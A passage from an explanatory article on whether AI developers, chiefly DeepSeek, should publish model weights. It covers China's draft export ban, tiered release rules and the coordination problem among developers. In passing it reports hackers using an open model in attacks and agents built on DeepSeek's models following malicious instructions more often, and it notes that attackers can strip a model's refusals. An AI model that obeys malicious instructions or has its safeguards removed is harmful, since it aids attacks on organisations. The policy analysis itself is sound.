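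China may soon have the strictest rules on publishing weights. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. An export ban on a model would in practice make it very hard to publish its weights, because anyone in the world could download them.

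The draft probably explains part of the developers' new caution. Ding and Anderson linked the weaker hacking abilities of recent models to the proposal, and a company that expects a ban has good reason to adjust its next release early. But the government has aims beyond preventing misuse. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, said Beijing increasingly saw these abilities as strategic assets. An export ban could keep a powerful model away from foreign criminals while leaving it available to the Chinese state.

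### How open weights help attackers and defenders

The strongest recent evidence for limits comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. In October 2026 its researchers said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. When Kapoor and colleagues assessed hacking in early 2024, they found no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, but attackers now evidently find such models useful.

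The number of countries does not show how much the model helped. The same hackers might have managed with another model or older tools, so estimating the model's marginal risk would require knowing which attacks would have failed without it. If the hackers used DeepSeek's service rather than running the model on their own computers, DeepSeek could have detected and banned them, and keeping the weights private would not have stopped them.

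CNAS prefers to judge Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far they are behind American ones. This is useful because a model eight months behind the frontier can still help someone break into a hospital's computer systems, yet people debating the issue often treat a gap of a few months as reassuring.

CNAS also reports that agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on American models. This is a good reason for a company to be careful about which agents it lets into its systems. It is less relevant to published weights, because a skilled attacker can remove a model's refusals anyway.

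DeepSeek argues that publishing weights speeds up research and business, lets outsiders examine how a model behaves, allows customers to keep sensitive data on their own computers, and reduces everyone's dependence on a single provider. Hugging Face benefited from having an alternative in July, when it turned to open-weight models after Anthropic's safeguards had blocked part of its investigation.

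Fangcun's founder similarly argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that independent researchers can examine open-weight models more thoroughly because they don't depend on the access a closed company chooses to give. This is true, though Fangcun's assessment of DeepSeek used only the public API. A developer could give researchers much of the same benefit by letting them study the weights on its computers, but the developer would then choose which researchers get access.

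These benefits are largest for models that many people can use safely, while a few models with unusual abilities pose the greatest danger. DeepSeek's tiers fit that difference fairly well, because most models would stay in L1 and be free to download. The disagreement is mostly about models near the frontier, where DeepSeek's customers would also notice a restriction most. Inc. Russia pointed out that companies would depend more on DeepSeek's cloud service if it kept those weights private. DeepSeek could then earn more from a safety decision, which is another reason to want outsiders to see how it made that decision.

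### When only one developer holds back

A company that needs to run a model on its own computers could also switch to Alibaba, Moonshot or another supplier of open models. DeepSeek would then lose users, while attackers could download an equivalent model as soon as a rival published one. This is a coordination problem, since all the developers might prefer that nobody publish a dangerous model, but each gains little by holding back alone.

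For illustration, suppose DeepSeek withholds a model and four other developers are close to having an equivalent. Each one that is willing to publish has a 20% chance of doing so in any month, independently of the others. If n developers are willing, the average wait until the first of them publishes is

average wait = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months

| Other developers willing to publish | Average wait for an equivalent |
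|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 2.8 months |
| 1 | 5.0 months |
| 0 | None of these developers publishes one |

The first rival to join DeepSeek in holding back adds only about 11 days to the wait, but the third adds more than two months. Until nearly all the others have agreed, each developer can therefore truthfully say its own restraint would hardly matter. In practice, developers watch one another, so one release may prompt several more and the wait could be shorter.

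DeepSeek's tiers reduce the disadvantage of being the first developer to restrict releases. The company holds a model back only until somebody else publishes a stronger one, so it does not have to give up the market permanently. If every developer adopted the same tiers, none could publish a frontier-level model without first finding a margin of safety, and none would lose users to a rival by following the rules. But a single developer outside the agreement could undo it by publishing a frontier-level model, because the others could then place all their weaker models in L1.

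Such an arrangement would also require the developers to define tiers in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that company frameworks differ in their thresholds, how often developers test, and how large a buffer they leave below a threshold. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model. Concordia's work with DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Huawei could make their standards more alike, but a mistake in Concordia's red lines could then affect several of the largest open-weight developers at once.

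A government can bind every developer in its country. China's draft ban would apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, so none of them could win foreign users by publishing what the others had withheld. Since Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, this could delay public access far longer than DeepSeek could alone. The ban would not bind foreign developers such as Meta and Mistral, and one of them might see the lack of Chinese competition as an opportunity.

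Decisions by closed developers affect these limits too. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If the frontier advances more slowly while open-weight models keep improving, DeepSeek's models will reach L3 sooner, and DeepSeek will have to decide whether to withhold them while its competitors are catching up.
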